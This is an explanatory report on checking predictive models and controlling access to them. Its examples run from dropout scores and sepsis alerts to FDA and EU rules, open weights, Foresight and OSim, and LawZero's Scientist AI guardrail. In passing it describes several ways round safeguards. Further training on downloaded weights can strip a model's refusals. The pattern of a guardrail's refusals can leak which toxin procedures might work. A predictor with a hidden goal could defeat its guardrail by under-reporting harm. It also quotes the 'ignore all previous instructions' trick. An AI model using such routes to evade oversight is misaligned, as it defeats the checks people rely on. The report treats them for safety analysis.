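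The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. About 80% of white pupils with a score of about 35% graduated. Non-white pupils with the same graduation rate had scores closer to 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues don't know whether this widened the gap between the groups.

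To find out whether the labels helped, the study used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils are almost alike, but schools were supposed to help the high-risk ones first, so the label would probably be the cause of any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero.

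These figures are consistent with a large benefit as well as none, since five points is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The method also measures effects only on pupils near a cut-off, so it can't detect benefits that reached everyone in a school, such as a counsellor paying more attention to dropout in general. But earlier randomised trials of similar systems were not encouraging. In one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, and the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured.

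One possible reason is that schools can't tell from a score alone what to do. The department offered training and online materials, but Liu and colleagues report that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received, so we can't tell whether the help failed or pupils never received it. Being labelled high-risk might also discourage pupils or lower their teachers' expectations. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil who thought her schools probably saw her as high-risk objected that "you're already labeling them". The estimate of 4.8 points combines any such harm with any benefit from the help.

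Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data, including facts about individual pupils, and another only on facts about schools and districts. They then used each model to pick the 11% of pupils with the lowest scores. Of the pupils picked by the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those picked by the second. In a year group of 65,000, each model would pick 7,150 pupils. If help raised each selected pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about 360 more pupils would graduate whichever model the state used.

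That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups, which no one has tested. Individual scores may be worth having if tutoring most helps the pupils furthest behind, but the school model could do better if tutoring most helps those who nearly pass, since its group had higher test scores. The school model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it is cheap, and just five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. It also draws attention to help that individual scores would not suggest, such as smaller classes.

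Wisconsin's education department (DPI) withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023 and told districts it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

### Checking a model after people start to act on it

A warning that works makes itself look wrong, as when the clinic's calls cut the share of correct flags from 47% to 24%.

Suppose the clinic then retrains the model on that year's records and phones anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The new model correctly gives the flagged patients a 24% risk, because that is their risk when a nurse phones them. So the clinic doesn't phone them the next year, and 47% stop. The model's accuracy about the past year led the clinic to drop the calls that had kept the risk low.

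Sepsis alerts can bias the evidence about their own accuracy in either direction. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture, usually of blood, and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would help the alert count as correct. It might also lead to early antibiotics that prevent organ failure, so that a correct alert counts as false. Version 2's alerts were live during the study, while version 1 ran silently, so either effect could have biased the comparison. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which suggests that neither effect was large, although the two could have cancelled out.

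An organisation can solve this problem by continuing to observe some people whose care doesn't depend on the model. One way is to randomise the roll-out. If 20 clinics are adopting a model, five each quarter, the organisation can draw lots for the order and compare the clinics that have the model with those still waiting. Patients at the last clinics wait nine months for something that may help them, but if there are only enough trainers to visit five clinics a quarter, some patients would have waited anyway. The comparison ends when the last clinics join, so a roll-out gives little evidence about whether the benefit lasts.

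A permanent held-out group can answer that question, but more patients stop treatment as a result. Suppose the clinic chooses 10% of its 1,700 flagged patients at random and doesn't phone them. About 80 of these 170 patients stop treatment, roughly 40 more than if the clinic had called them. The clinic learns that its calls reduce the rate of stopping by 24 percentage points, give or take 8. If it held out only 50 patients, about 12 more would stop treatment instead of 40, but the margin of error would grow to 14 points.

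A randomized comparison can be easier to justify when resources are scarce. If the nurses have time for only 1,000 calls, the clinic can choose those patients by lot from the 1,700 it flagged and use the other 700 as the comparison group. Nobody goes without a call for the sake of research. Choosing by lot would lose some of the benefit if the clinic knew which flagged patients a call would help most, but a plain list of flags doesn't include that information.

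The remaining option is to estimate causal effects from ordinary records, as Perdomo and colleagues did. This doesn't require withholding help from anyone, but the estimate may be imprecise, and it is wrong if the people who received help differed from the others in unrecorded ways. Better records reduce that risk, but a fraudster could steal a file on why each patient got a call.

It is hard to know in advance which of these experiments are harmless. The alerts in the kidney trial had seemed harmless too, yet at two of its hospitals more patients died with them than without them. An independent committee should watch the results and be able to stop the trial. Introducing the system everywhere at once would avoid denying it to anyone, but it would also expose everyone to any harm from the alerts and leave no comparison group to reveal that harm.

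### Testing for misuse

These tests don't measure what a thief or an insurer could do with the clinic's model. To find out, the clinic could give testers a receptionist's access and ask them to build a list of wavering patients. It should then report how much better they do with the model than without it. The testers might find, for example, that they can export all 1,700 names in a minute, which accuracy figures would not show.

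Such a test looks for outsiders and careless staff. It doesn't help much when the owner of the system is the danger. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, consider this case for simulations in which many language-model agents play the members of a population. They give two scenarios:

- A simulation of the crowd at a large event can help its organisers or an attacker, like the stadium's evacuation model.
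- A simulation of immigrants' behaviour can help a government to design better housing, education and health services. It can also show a nativist government how immigrants respond to different kinds of raid, so that it can deport as many as possible.

In the second scenario, both users might be lawful governments, and the same simulation could pass from one to the other after an election.

Luo and colleagues also doubt that ordinary validation can work here, because nobody can observe the results of a policy that no government has adopted. This is a little too pessimistic, since a developer can test a simulation against past policies and randomised trials. But passing those tests is weak evidence that the simulation will correctly predict the effects of a very different policy.

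They propose three preconditions for letting simulations inform important policy decisions:

1. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. If a simulation predicts behaviour by race, income, immigration status or disability, it should play a significant role only if its developers have calibrated it with the communities concerned, checked it against what those communities report, and disclosed what it can't capture.
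2. Developers should not simulate populations without their participation. Communities should help to choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest how officials interpret the results.
3. There should be no simulation without accountability. The official record should name whoever commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. The body that commissioned it should not control the validation, and the people affected should have a defined way to challenge it.

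Developers would also publish "simulation development and deployment reports". Each report would state who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that validation was enough, who should interpret the results, and how its uses have turned out. Developers would update the report whenever they applied the simulation to a new problem.

### Could anyone meet the simulation preconditions, and who would enforce them?

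The accountability rules are the most practical. A ministry that buys a simulation can write them into the contract, name an outside validator and publish the report, much as it would for an engineering survey. Luo and colleagues argue that American anti-discrimination law needs such a record in any case, because a court must be able to trace a decision to someone.

Participation, the second precondition, is harder to meet and may be dangerous for immigrants. People without legal status have good reason not to help the state model their behaviour. Those who do take part will make the simulation more accurate, which also makes it more useful for planning raids. Requiring participation could therefore worsen the misuse in the second scenario unless something else prevents the simulation from being passed to other users.

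It is also unclear who can speak for a community, since its members disagree. Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between the simulation and the community's reports as a failure of the model, but people often mispredict their own behaviour. A divergence is a good reason to investigate, though the model will sometimes be right.

The first precondition also has a drawback. When developers can't meet it, they should limit the simulation to groups for which validation is feasible and state prominently whom it leaves out. Planners who left disabled people out of an evacuation simulation would have a validated model that excludes the people most likely to need help. The warning would be useful only if the planners found out in some other way what disabled people need.

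Luo and colleagues do not name an enforcer. They expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, and argue that voluntary guidelines can work better while few people build and use them. Such guidelines could influence researchers and cautious officials, but they would not restrain a government that wants to use a simulation against the people in it, because that government could commission its own and publish nothing. A plan for raids would then never have to appear in the public record, on which the third precondition depends. Legislators could forbid agencies to use simulations that lack a published report, but courts or auditors could enforce that rule only after someone discovered the simulation.

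### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device, with requirements that can include clearance or approval before sale. Software is exempt under a 2016 law if it meets all four of these criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
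- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current version on 29 January. Software normally has to offer options rather than one specific directive. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January revision softened this requirement. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

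Whether the FDA regulates a predictive program depends heavily on urgency. The agency would not regulate a program that predicts the long-term risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, but it would regulate one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. A doctor in a hurry has no time to check the program's reasoning, and people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have to act fast. For this reason, the agency counts software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a medical device.

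The clinic's six-month forecast would probably not be regulated as a medical device if it showed the nurse how it calculated its scores. It might be regulated if it used facts such as home ownership, unless accepted medical sources supported their relevance to care. It would be regulated as a device if it sent its scores to patients.

For exempt software, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated it, on what data, and with what results. The doctor can then judge whether it suits her patients. In practice this leaves validation to her, and few doctors have the data or the time for it. Hospitals are much better placed to do it, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

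JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which explained how to show that a program's output is medically meaningful and accurate in practice. The version of 29 January still lists that document among the FDA's existing policies.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach, but its main duties don't apply yet. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Providers of high-risk systems will have to:

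- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- train and test it on relevant and sufficiently representative data
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- tell users how accurate it is and where it may fail
- design it so that people can oversee it
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure
- assess whether it complies before sale, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents

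A system's classification under the Act depends on its use. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, so the system the insurer used to set Ana's premium from her score would be high-risk. The clinic's phone list might not be, unless it counted as a medical device. A simulation of immigrants that assessed no individual would probably not be high-risk either, because the Act's entries on migration mainly concern assessments of particular people.

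These duties cover much of the first three claims and part of the fifth. If a system continues to learn after sale, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. Something similar happened when the clinic retrained its model. But the Act imposes no general duty to show that a system improves decisions. A dropout score as accurate as Wisconsin's could comply without evidence that it had helped any pupils. Separate EU law also requires clinical evidence for medical devices.

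The two regulators differ most on misuse. The FDA's four criteria concern error and over-reliance, and none requires a developer to consider someone who wants to do harm. Under the AI Act, providers must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that they could expect from ordinary human behaviour. They must also protect the system against attacks such as corrupted training data. A provider of a high-risk patient score should therefore foresee that an insurer might want it. However, the duty to address misuse covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it gives users, and neither would stop a buyer who has a complete copy of the scores and intends to misuse them.

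## Who gets the model, its data and its weights

The surest way to stop a buyer from misusing a complete copy of the clinic's scores is never to give them one. Managed access means releasing a model or its data only to approved users, for stated purposes and under conditions. It vets the people who will use the system, which validating the system does not do.

### From secure environments to free downloads

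A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the owner can't see what they do with it. The main forms of release differ in how much control the owner keeps.

| Form of release | What the owner can observe | What the owner can limit | What the owner can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside a secure data environment | Who logs in, what they run and what they want to take out | The data, the software and the results that leave | All access, at once |
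| Query access, where users send inputs and receive outputs | Every input and output | The number and kind of queries | All further answers |
| Copies for approved users | Who received a copy, and whatever an audit finds | Users' conduct, by contract | Permission, although a user may secretly keep a copy |
| Public download under a research licence | Roughly how many people download it | Only what a court would enforce | Permission, in theory |
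| Public download with few conditions | Roughly how many people download it | Almost nothing | Nothing that people already have |

Suppose the clinic gives its nurses query access and limits each account to 30 scores a day. A thief with one nurse's password would need 334 days to score all 10,000 patients. With ten passwords he would need 34 days, but ten accounts that used their full allowance every day would look suspicious. Such limits obstruct planners, who may need thousands of predictions. The clinic also can't take back answers it has given, and someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model.

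Owners who hand out copies rely more on trust. In June 2026 NHS England (2026) spent four days remotely auditing the cancer-test company GRAIL and Queen Mary University of London. The auditors checked whether both handled NHS data as their contract, their data sharing agreement and their own policies required. Such an audit can reveal poor procedures, but it could easily miss a copy on someone's private drive.

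A licence can forbid certain uses of a publicly downloadable model, but it can't technically prevent them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's downloadable models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. People who have the weights can also remove a model's built-in refusals at little cost by training it further. Some people weaken these safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task.

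An owner can open a closed model later but can't close one that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to start with a more closed release when the risks are unclear, but a weaker one if other developers have already released something similar. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model with minimal testing even though another would consider it too dangerous to release.

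### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

NHS England kept Foresight, a health prediction model, in the most closed of these forms. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at King's College London and University College London tried an early version at two NHS trusts, then trained a national one on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data covering more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as diagnoses, hospital admissions and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. The aim, according to King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), was to predict events such as heart attacks for groups of patients,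 so that health services could intervene earlier.

Only approved researchers could use the data, and both the data and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. NHS staff had to check every result before it left the environment, to make sure nobody could use it to identify a patient.

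*NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the researchers started from Llama 2, a much more open model whose weights Meta lets people download, and that Meta gained no access to patient data. If Meta had only let people query the model on its own computers, the researchers would have had to send it the records. Open weights can therefore help an institution keep its data private.

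None of these controls addressed the objection that stopped the project. GP practices had supplied some of the records for Covid-19 research. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known the records were being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, wanted to be sure that the data was not being used "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

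NHS England paused the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement. King's College London had already stated that the model was restricted to Covid-related research. So the two sides disagreed about whether the original permission covered this use and who should have known.

The project still seems to be paused. NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, and medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which dates from after August 2026, both describe it that way. medConfidential campaigns for patient confidentiality and is fiercely critical of the researchers. It says the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. Outsiders can't easily check this. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled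 world* (2026) notes that the investigation report seems not to be public, and the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it.

The dispute was about permission to use the data, not about the model's accuracy. According to the researchers' August 2026 preprint, quoted by medConfidential, they had trained several versions before the pause and measured how well these predicted "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes", but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. The doctors therefore objected without knowing how accurate the model was, and they would have objected to a perfect model too. A health service needs to check both permission and accuracy, because a model trained on properly obtained data can still be useless.

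In February 2026, the health secretary widened the permission for sharing the GP records. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) explains that NHS England could previously share the data only for Covid-19 research but can now share it for wider research. According to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service*, this covers only approved studies whose participants have consented, with a separate procedure for people who lack the capacity to decide. When the change was still a draft, doctors' representatives worried that this limit would not hold in practice, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*. The new permission doesn't obviously help Foresight even if the limit holds, because Foresight used the records of most of the population, not just those of volunteers.

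medConfidential argues that a large model should never leave a secure environment at all. Researchers should test it there and release only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Doctors can read and challenge a finding like that, whereas a released model might allow someone to extract patients' records. But a general finding doesn't give a nurse a score for Ana. If the NHS wanted individual predictions, it could run the model on its own computers and give staff query access, provided that it had permission to use the records for this.

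### Publishing models of human behaviour

Researchers who build simulations of people often release them much more freely. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model called OSim to respond as people would, using 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. It averaged 64.6 on 23 tests of simulating people, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 65.5, though OSim is small enough to run on a single good graphics card. Zhou and colleagues released the model, the data and the training method.

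OSim's developers acknowledge that it is dual-use. It could help someone impersonate real people, write manipulative dialogue on a large scale, or pass off invented survey participants as real ones. Their safeguards are a research-oriented licence, a list of intended and discouraged uses, and reminders to label the output as synthetic. They also removed duplicate conversations and those containing personal details from the training data. This data cleaning is the only safeguard that still protects people if a user ignores the guidance.

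Commercial models can already simulate people about as well as OSim, which is one argument for releasing it. But their owners can watch for abuse and close accounts, and Zhou and colleagues can't do this once someone has downloaded OSim. OSim also writes more like a person. It scored 11.9 on a measure of how human a text seems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring large commercial model in that comparison, scored 7.0. Human-like writing is useful for testing a customer service program on realistic customers, and equally useful to a fraudster who wants Ana to think she is chatting with another patient. OSim probably wouldn't help the fraudster much to predict what Ana herself will do. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulating average behaviour better doesn't mean simulating any particular population better.

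In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) defend releasing a test rather than a model. The test uses real conversations from counselling and persuasion. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and infers what a speaker believes, wants and feels, and how much they trust the other person. In a separate second task, the model receives only a description of the speaker's state of mind and chooses which of four continuations fits. Most of the 14 models did well on the first task but no better than guessing on the second, though Gemini 3 Pro got about 83% of the second task right.

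Yadav and colleagues recognise that a model with this ability could help manipulators to target people. They argue that hiding the test doesn't prevent this and "simply blinds the AI safety community to potential harm". That is a good argument for publishing a test, which can't itself predict anyone, but it doesn't justify publishing a model such as OSim, which manipulators could use directly.

Even so, a test can do harm without containing a model. A manipulator can use its results to choose a system, and developers can use its questions for training. Zhou and colleagues did something similar. They trained a separate version of their model for each of their 23 tests, using the test's own scoring as the reward, and then combined what these versions had learned. A partial remedy is to publish the method and some of the questions but keep the rest private.

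The DialToM study also illustrates two limits of query access. When Yadav and colleagues gave Mistral 24B, a smaller downloadable model, Gemini's written reasoning about each counselling question, Mistral's score rose from 6% to 60%. Gemini had already eliminated wrong answers to the same questions, so Mistral may not have gained a skill it could use elsewhere. But some of a closed model's ability can clearly reach other systems through its answers. Google discontinued that preview version of Gemini on 9 March 2026, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the result. An owner who can withdraw a model to stop abuse can also end independent testing of it, even unintentionally.

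### Withholding biological data

Developers of biological models have tried to release the weights while holding back a dangerous ability. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2, a model of DNA that anyone can download. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, and they reported that the model performed poorly on such viruses. James Black and colleagues later found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Withholding data therefore makes misuse harder, but someone who has the data may still be able to restore the ability in a downloaded model.

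This has led researchers to propose controls on the data itself. In 2026 a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University suggested sorting biological data into levels, similar to laboratory safety levels. Most data would remain open, and users would need approval only for the small share that would most help a model predict dangerous properties. Such controls would be most effective for unpublished data, since existing public datasets have already been widely copied.

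In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere applied managed access to their own study of the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They found that the software could miss some harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned, and they worked with its makers to improve it. They published the general result but deposited the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which reviews each request and grants access in tiers according to the hazard. Other scientists can still check the work, and anyone who wants the data to evade screening has to apply by name. The arrangement needs a trusted body to judge applicants and funding for as long as the data remain dangerous.

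### Access for verified users

A harmless question and a dangerous one can use exactly the same words. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a system which sees only the words must therefore sometimes refuse a vaccine researcher or help an attacker. Users can explain themselves in the chat, but an attacker can invent an explanation. Wybitul proposes that systems should rely on facts that are harder to fake:

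1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge in a field into categories according to risk.
2. The company decides what a user must prove for each category, from identity for moderate risks to a professional safety certificate for high ones.
3. Software identifies the category of each answer as the model produces it.
4. If the user lacks the necessary proof, the system refuses, or in doubtful cases answers but keeps closer records.

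Requiring verification is meant to stop attackers who split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, because the parts would require verification too. Wybitul estimates that identity checks cost less than $2 per user. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. By comparison, an existing safety filter wrongly blocks about 0.5%.

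These figures understate the burden on some users. Most people never ask about pathogens, so the 0.85% would fall largely on biologists, who might face the check many times a day until they had the right certificate. Wybitul acknowledges that a certificate that exists in one country may not exist in another, and suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one. Outsiders who investigate a system have the same problem. The journalists who examined Wisconsin's dropout scores had no professional certificate for that work, and a school authority would have had little reason to approve them.

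Wybitul also argues that a company can require verification only for questions it would otherwise refuse, so that legitimate users gain something and nobody loses anything. This is true for users, but safety may suffer, because anyone who steals or borrows a credential can also get the answers the company now gives to verified users. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how strict the checks are, and stricter checks exclude more legitimate people.

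Verifying users also reduces their privacy, because a company must connect real names with what people ask. A record that a named person keeps asking about HIV treatment is sensitive even if the company never shares it. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging methods that protect users' identities, but an investigator tracing an attack needs to know who asked.

### When the authorised user is the problem

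Wybitul's main example is biology, where laboratories already have safety rules and certificates. Nobody issues a comparable certificate for predicting people. A check on identity or profession would stop the fraudster who wants the clinic's scores, unless he used a stolen account. The insurer would pass because it is a registered company with named staff and a lawful business. Verifying who users are does not establish how they will use the predictions, and the harm here depends on that use.

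The sheriff's office in Pasco County was a public authority using its own records when it harassed families on its list. Stricter verification would have kept the list from outsiders but left it with the deputies. Nor would it stop a government that commissions its own simulation of immigrants to plan raids. Verified access can even make such misuse harder to discover, because it keeps out people who might expose it.

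An approval process can also fail to control what users do after they get access. Özcan and colleagues recommend restricting downloads to credentialed researchers and cite UK Biobank, which holds health data from volunteers, as a model. But Digital Health News' *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* mentions reports that UK Biobank shared sensitive data with insurance companies and that a right-wing group misused its data for "race science". UK Biobank denies both. medConfidential also claims that copies of the data leaked online and that UK Biobank's supposedly secure platform let users download everything. These accusations come from critics and don't establish how much harm followed, but they make UK Biobank a less reassuring example than Özcan and colleagues suggest.

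Control over who gets the data can also move from one body to another. In England each GP practice currently controls its patients' records and decides who may use them, but *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) describes a proposal to move that control from clinicians to politicians. A minister might make better decisions than thousands of separate practices, and could share data for useful research much faster. But patients who confided in their doctor did not choose to trust a minister, and a later minister may want to use the same records for other purposes.

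### Tying a model to its purpose

European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A trained model can fall outside this rule if it counts as anonymous. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), Rainer Mühlhoff, who developed the idea of predictive privacy, and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose attaching a purpose to the model as well as the data. The purpose would still apply when someone sells or shares the model. They are concerned about cases where researchers train a psychiatric model on patients' data to improve diagnosis, and an employer later uses it to screen job applicants.

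If the stated purpose of the clinic's model were to offer support to patients who may stop treatment, the insurer could not lawfully use it to set premiums, even if the clinic were willing to sell it. This limit would restrain authorised institutions, which identity checks don't do. It would also protect the 8,000 patients who refused to let the clinic train on their records, because it applies to everyone the model scores.

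How much a stated purpose restricts a model's use depends on how narrowly it is written. Foresight was restricted to Covid-related research, yet the people who announced it talked about predicting hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses. Covid can indirectly cause heart attacks and many other things, so even "Covid-related" could cover a wide range of research, and "improving health" would allow more. A general language model is harder to restrict by purpose because its developer sells it for almost any task. A purpose would have to be set for each application that someone builds with it.

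Enforcement depends on the form of release. In a secure environment, the owner can compare what users run with the purpose they stated. With query access, the owner can look for requests that follow a pattern typical of an insurer. If an insurer has its own copy of the weights, a regulator may learn of the new use only when someone like Ana asks why her premium has risen.

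## Checking each answer before it is released

An owner who lets people query a model without giving them a copy can also decide whether to release each answer. Giving an answer is an action, and a model can try to predict its consequences as it would for any other action. A system could use a guardrail, which estimates the probability that harm follows if the system gives a particular answer, much as the clinic estimates the effect of a phone call, and withholds the answer if that probability is too high.

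*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes an early version of this check, which considers many theories about the world, each with its own estimate of the probability of harm. If one of the theories is true, the true probability is no higher than the highest estimate. Suppose three theories give estimates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 6%, and their weights based on the evidence are 70%, 29% and 1%. The weighted average is about 0.35%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would release the answer if it used the average but block it if it used the highest estimate. Including more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but also blocks more answers.

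### How Scientist AI would work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. They suggested that a second copy of the system could withhold predictions that would influence the world in unacceptable ways, such as by swaying an election. LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the design in much more detail.

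Ordinary language models learn to continue text whether or not it is true. For Scientist AI, software would first mark each record in the data as a fact or a communication act. Measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results count as facts. Nearly everything else is a communication act, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. If a patient writes on a forum that the clinic's drug ruins her sleep, the data would state that she wrote this, but whether the drug disturbs sleep would remain an open question for the predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as words that someone wrote, so this familiar trick should have little effect.

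Developers would then train a predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a starting estimate on the evidence. Suppose the starting estimate is a 20% chance that the drug disturbs sleep, and the complaints on the forum are four times as likely if it does as if it does not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, so the posterior is 50%. The full system would start from a vast range of possible explanations of the world, favour simpler ones, and give more probability to those that explain the data best. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so a component called the Explainer would generate intermediate statements that might be relevant, and the predictor would estimate their probabilities and average over them.

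Training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. To avoid this incentive, developers would score the predictor only against a fixed set of data. They would not use the results of its published answers to adjust it or choose between versions, although they could add those results to the data for a later model. The predictor could still forecast what its answers would cause, but training would never have rewarded it for causing anything. This condition is called consequence-invariance, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that it is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

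Finally, an outer program called the scaffold queries the predictor for an answer and for how much harm that answer would cause, then either releases the answer or returns "noprediction". If several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the bank run, the scaffold may choose the one with the least predicted harm. This is a form of steering, so the design confines it to the scaffold's code, where the criteria must be explicit so that people can audit them.

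### The rule for withholding an answer

The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it doesn't. Both are expressed as log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

excess = logit P(H | c, do(answer)) − logit P(H | c, do(withhold))

Here H is the harmful event, and c is the information the system has about the situation. The program withholds the answer if the excess is at least α, a threshold the designers choose. If answering makes harm less likely, the excess counts as zero.

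Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer and 0.4% if it releases the answer. The log-odds of harm are −6.91 and −5.52, so releasing the answer raises them by about 1.39. A threshold of 1 on this increase would block the answer, while a threshold of 2 would release it. A threshold of 1 lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7, and a threshold of 2 by up to about 7.4.

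Because the rule measures relative change, it can be strict about small risks and lenient about large ones. With a threshold of 1, it releases an answer that raises the probability of harm from 10% to 20%, because the excess is only 0.81. Releasing that answer in 1,000 cases would lead to 100 more harmful events, compared with only three more for the answer that the same threshold blocks. Designers who care about the number of people harmed would also need an absolute limit.

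In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the program returns "noprediction".

But a refusal can itself reveal information. The program would probably answer if a procedure were certain to fail, since saying so would probably be safe, so a refusal suggests that the procedure might work. A user could therefore submit 100 procedures and keep those that the program refuses to discuss. The formula makes this worse, because a revealing refusal raises the probability of harm without an answer, which makes answering look less harmful by comparison. It would be safer to refuse every question of this kind, whatever the answer is.

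### Could training produce a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. A predictor with a hidden goal could defeat it by giving a low estimate for any answer that served that goal. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a predictor.

The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit, A_safe. This covers the whole period of use and compares it with never answering at all. The theorem states that

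P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The predictors that could exist before training can be sorted into groups, so that those in each group are about equally far from the training target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

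The proof is simple algebra once we assume that C_bad exists. But nobody can calculate either number directly, so the case for safety depends on arguments that both are small.

According to the argument about R_shell, serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot that could severely harm 100 users, each through 100 crucial messages. For all of that harm to occur, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

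The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper offers the number only as an illustration. But real errors often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge most of the 10,000 messages. The paper accepts that such a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but argues that it should be rare among predictors that fit the data equally well.

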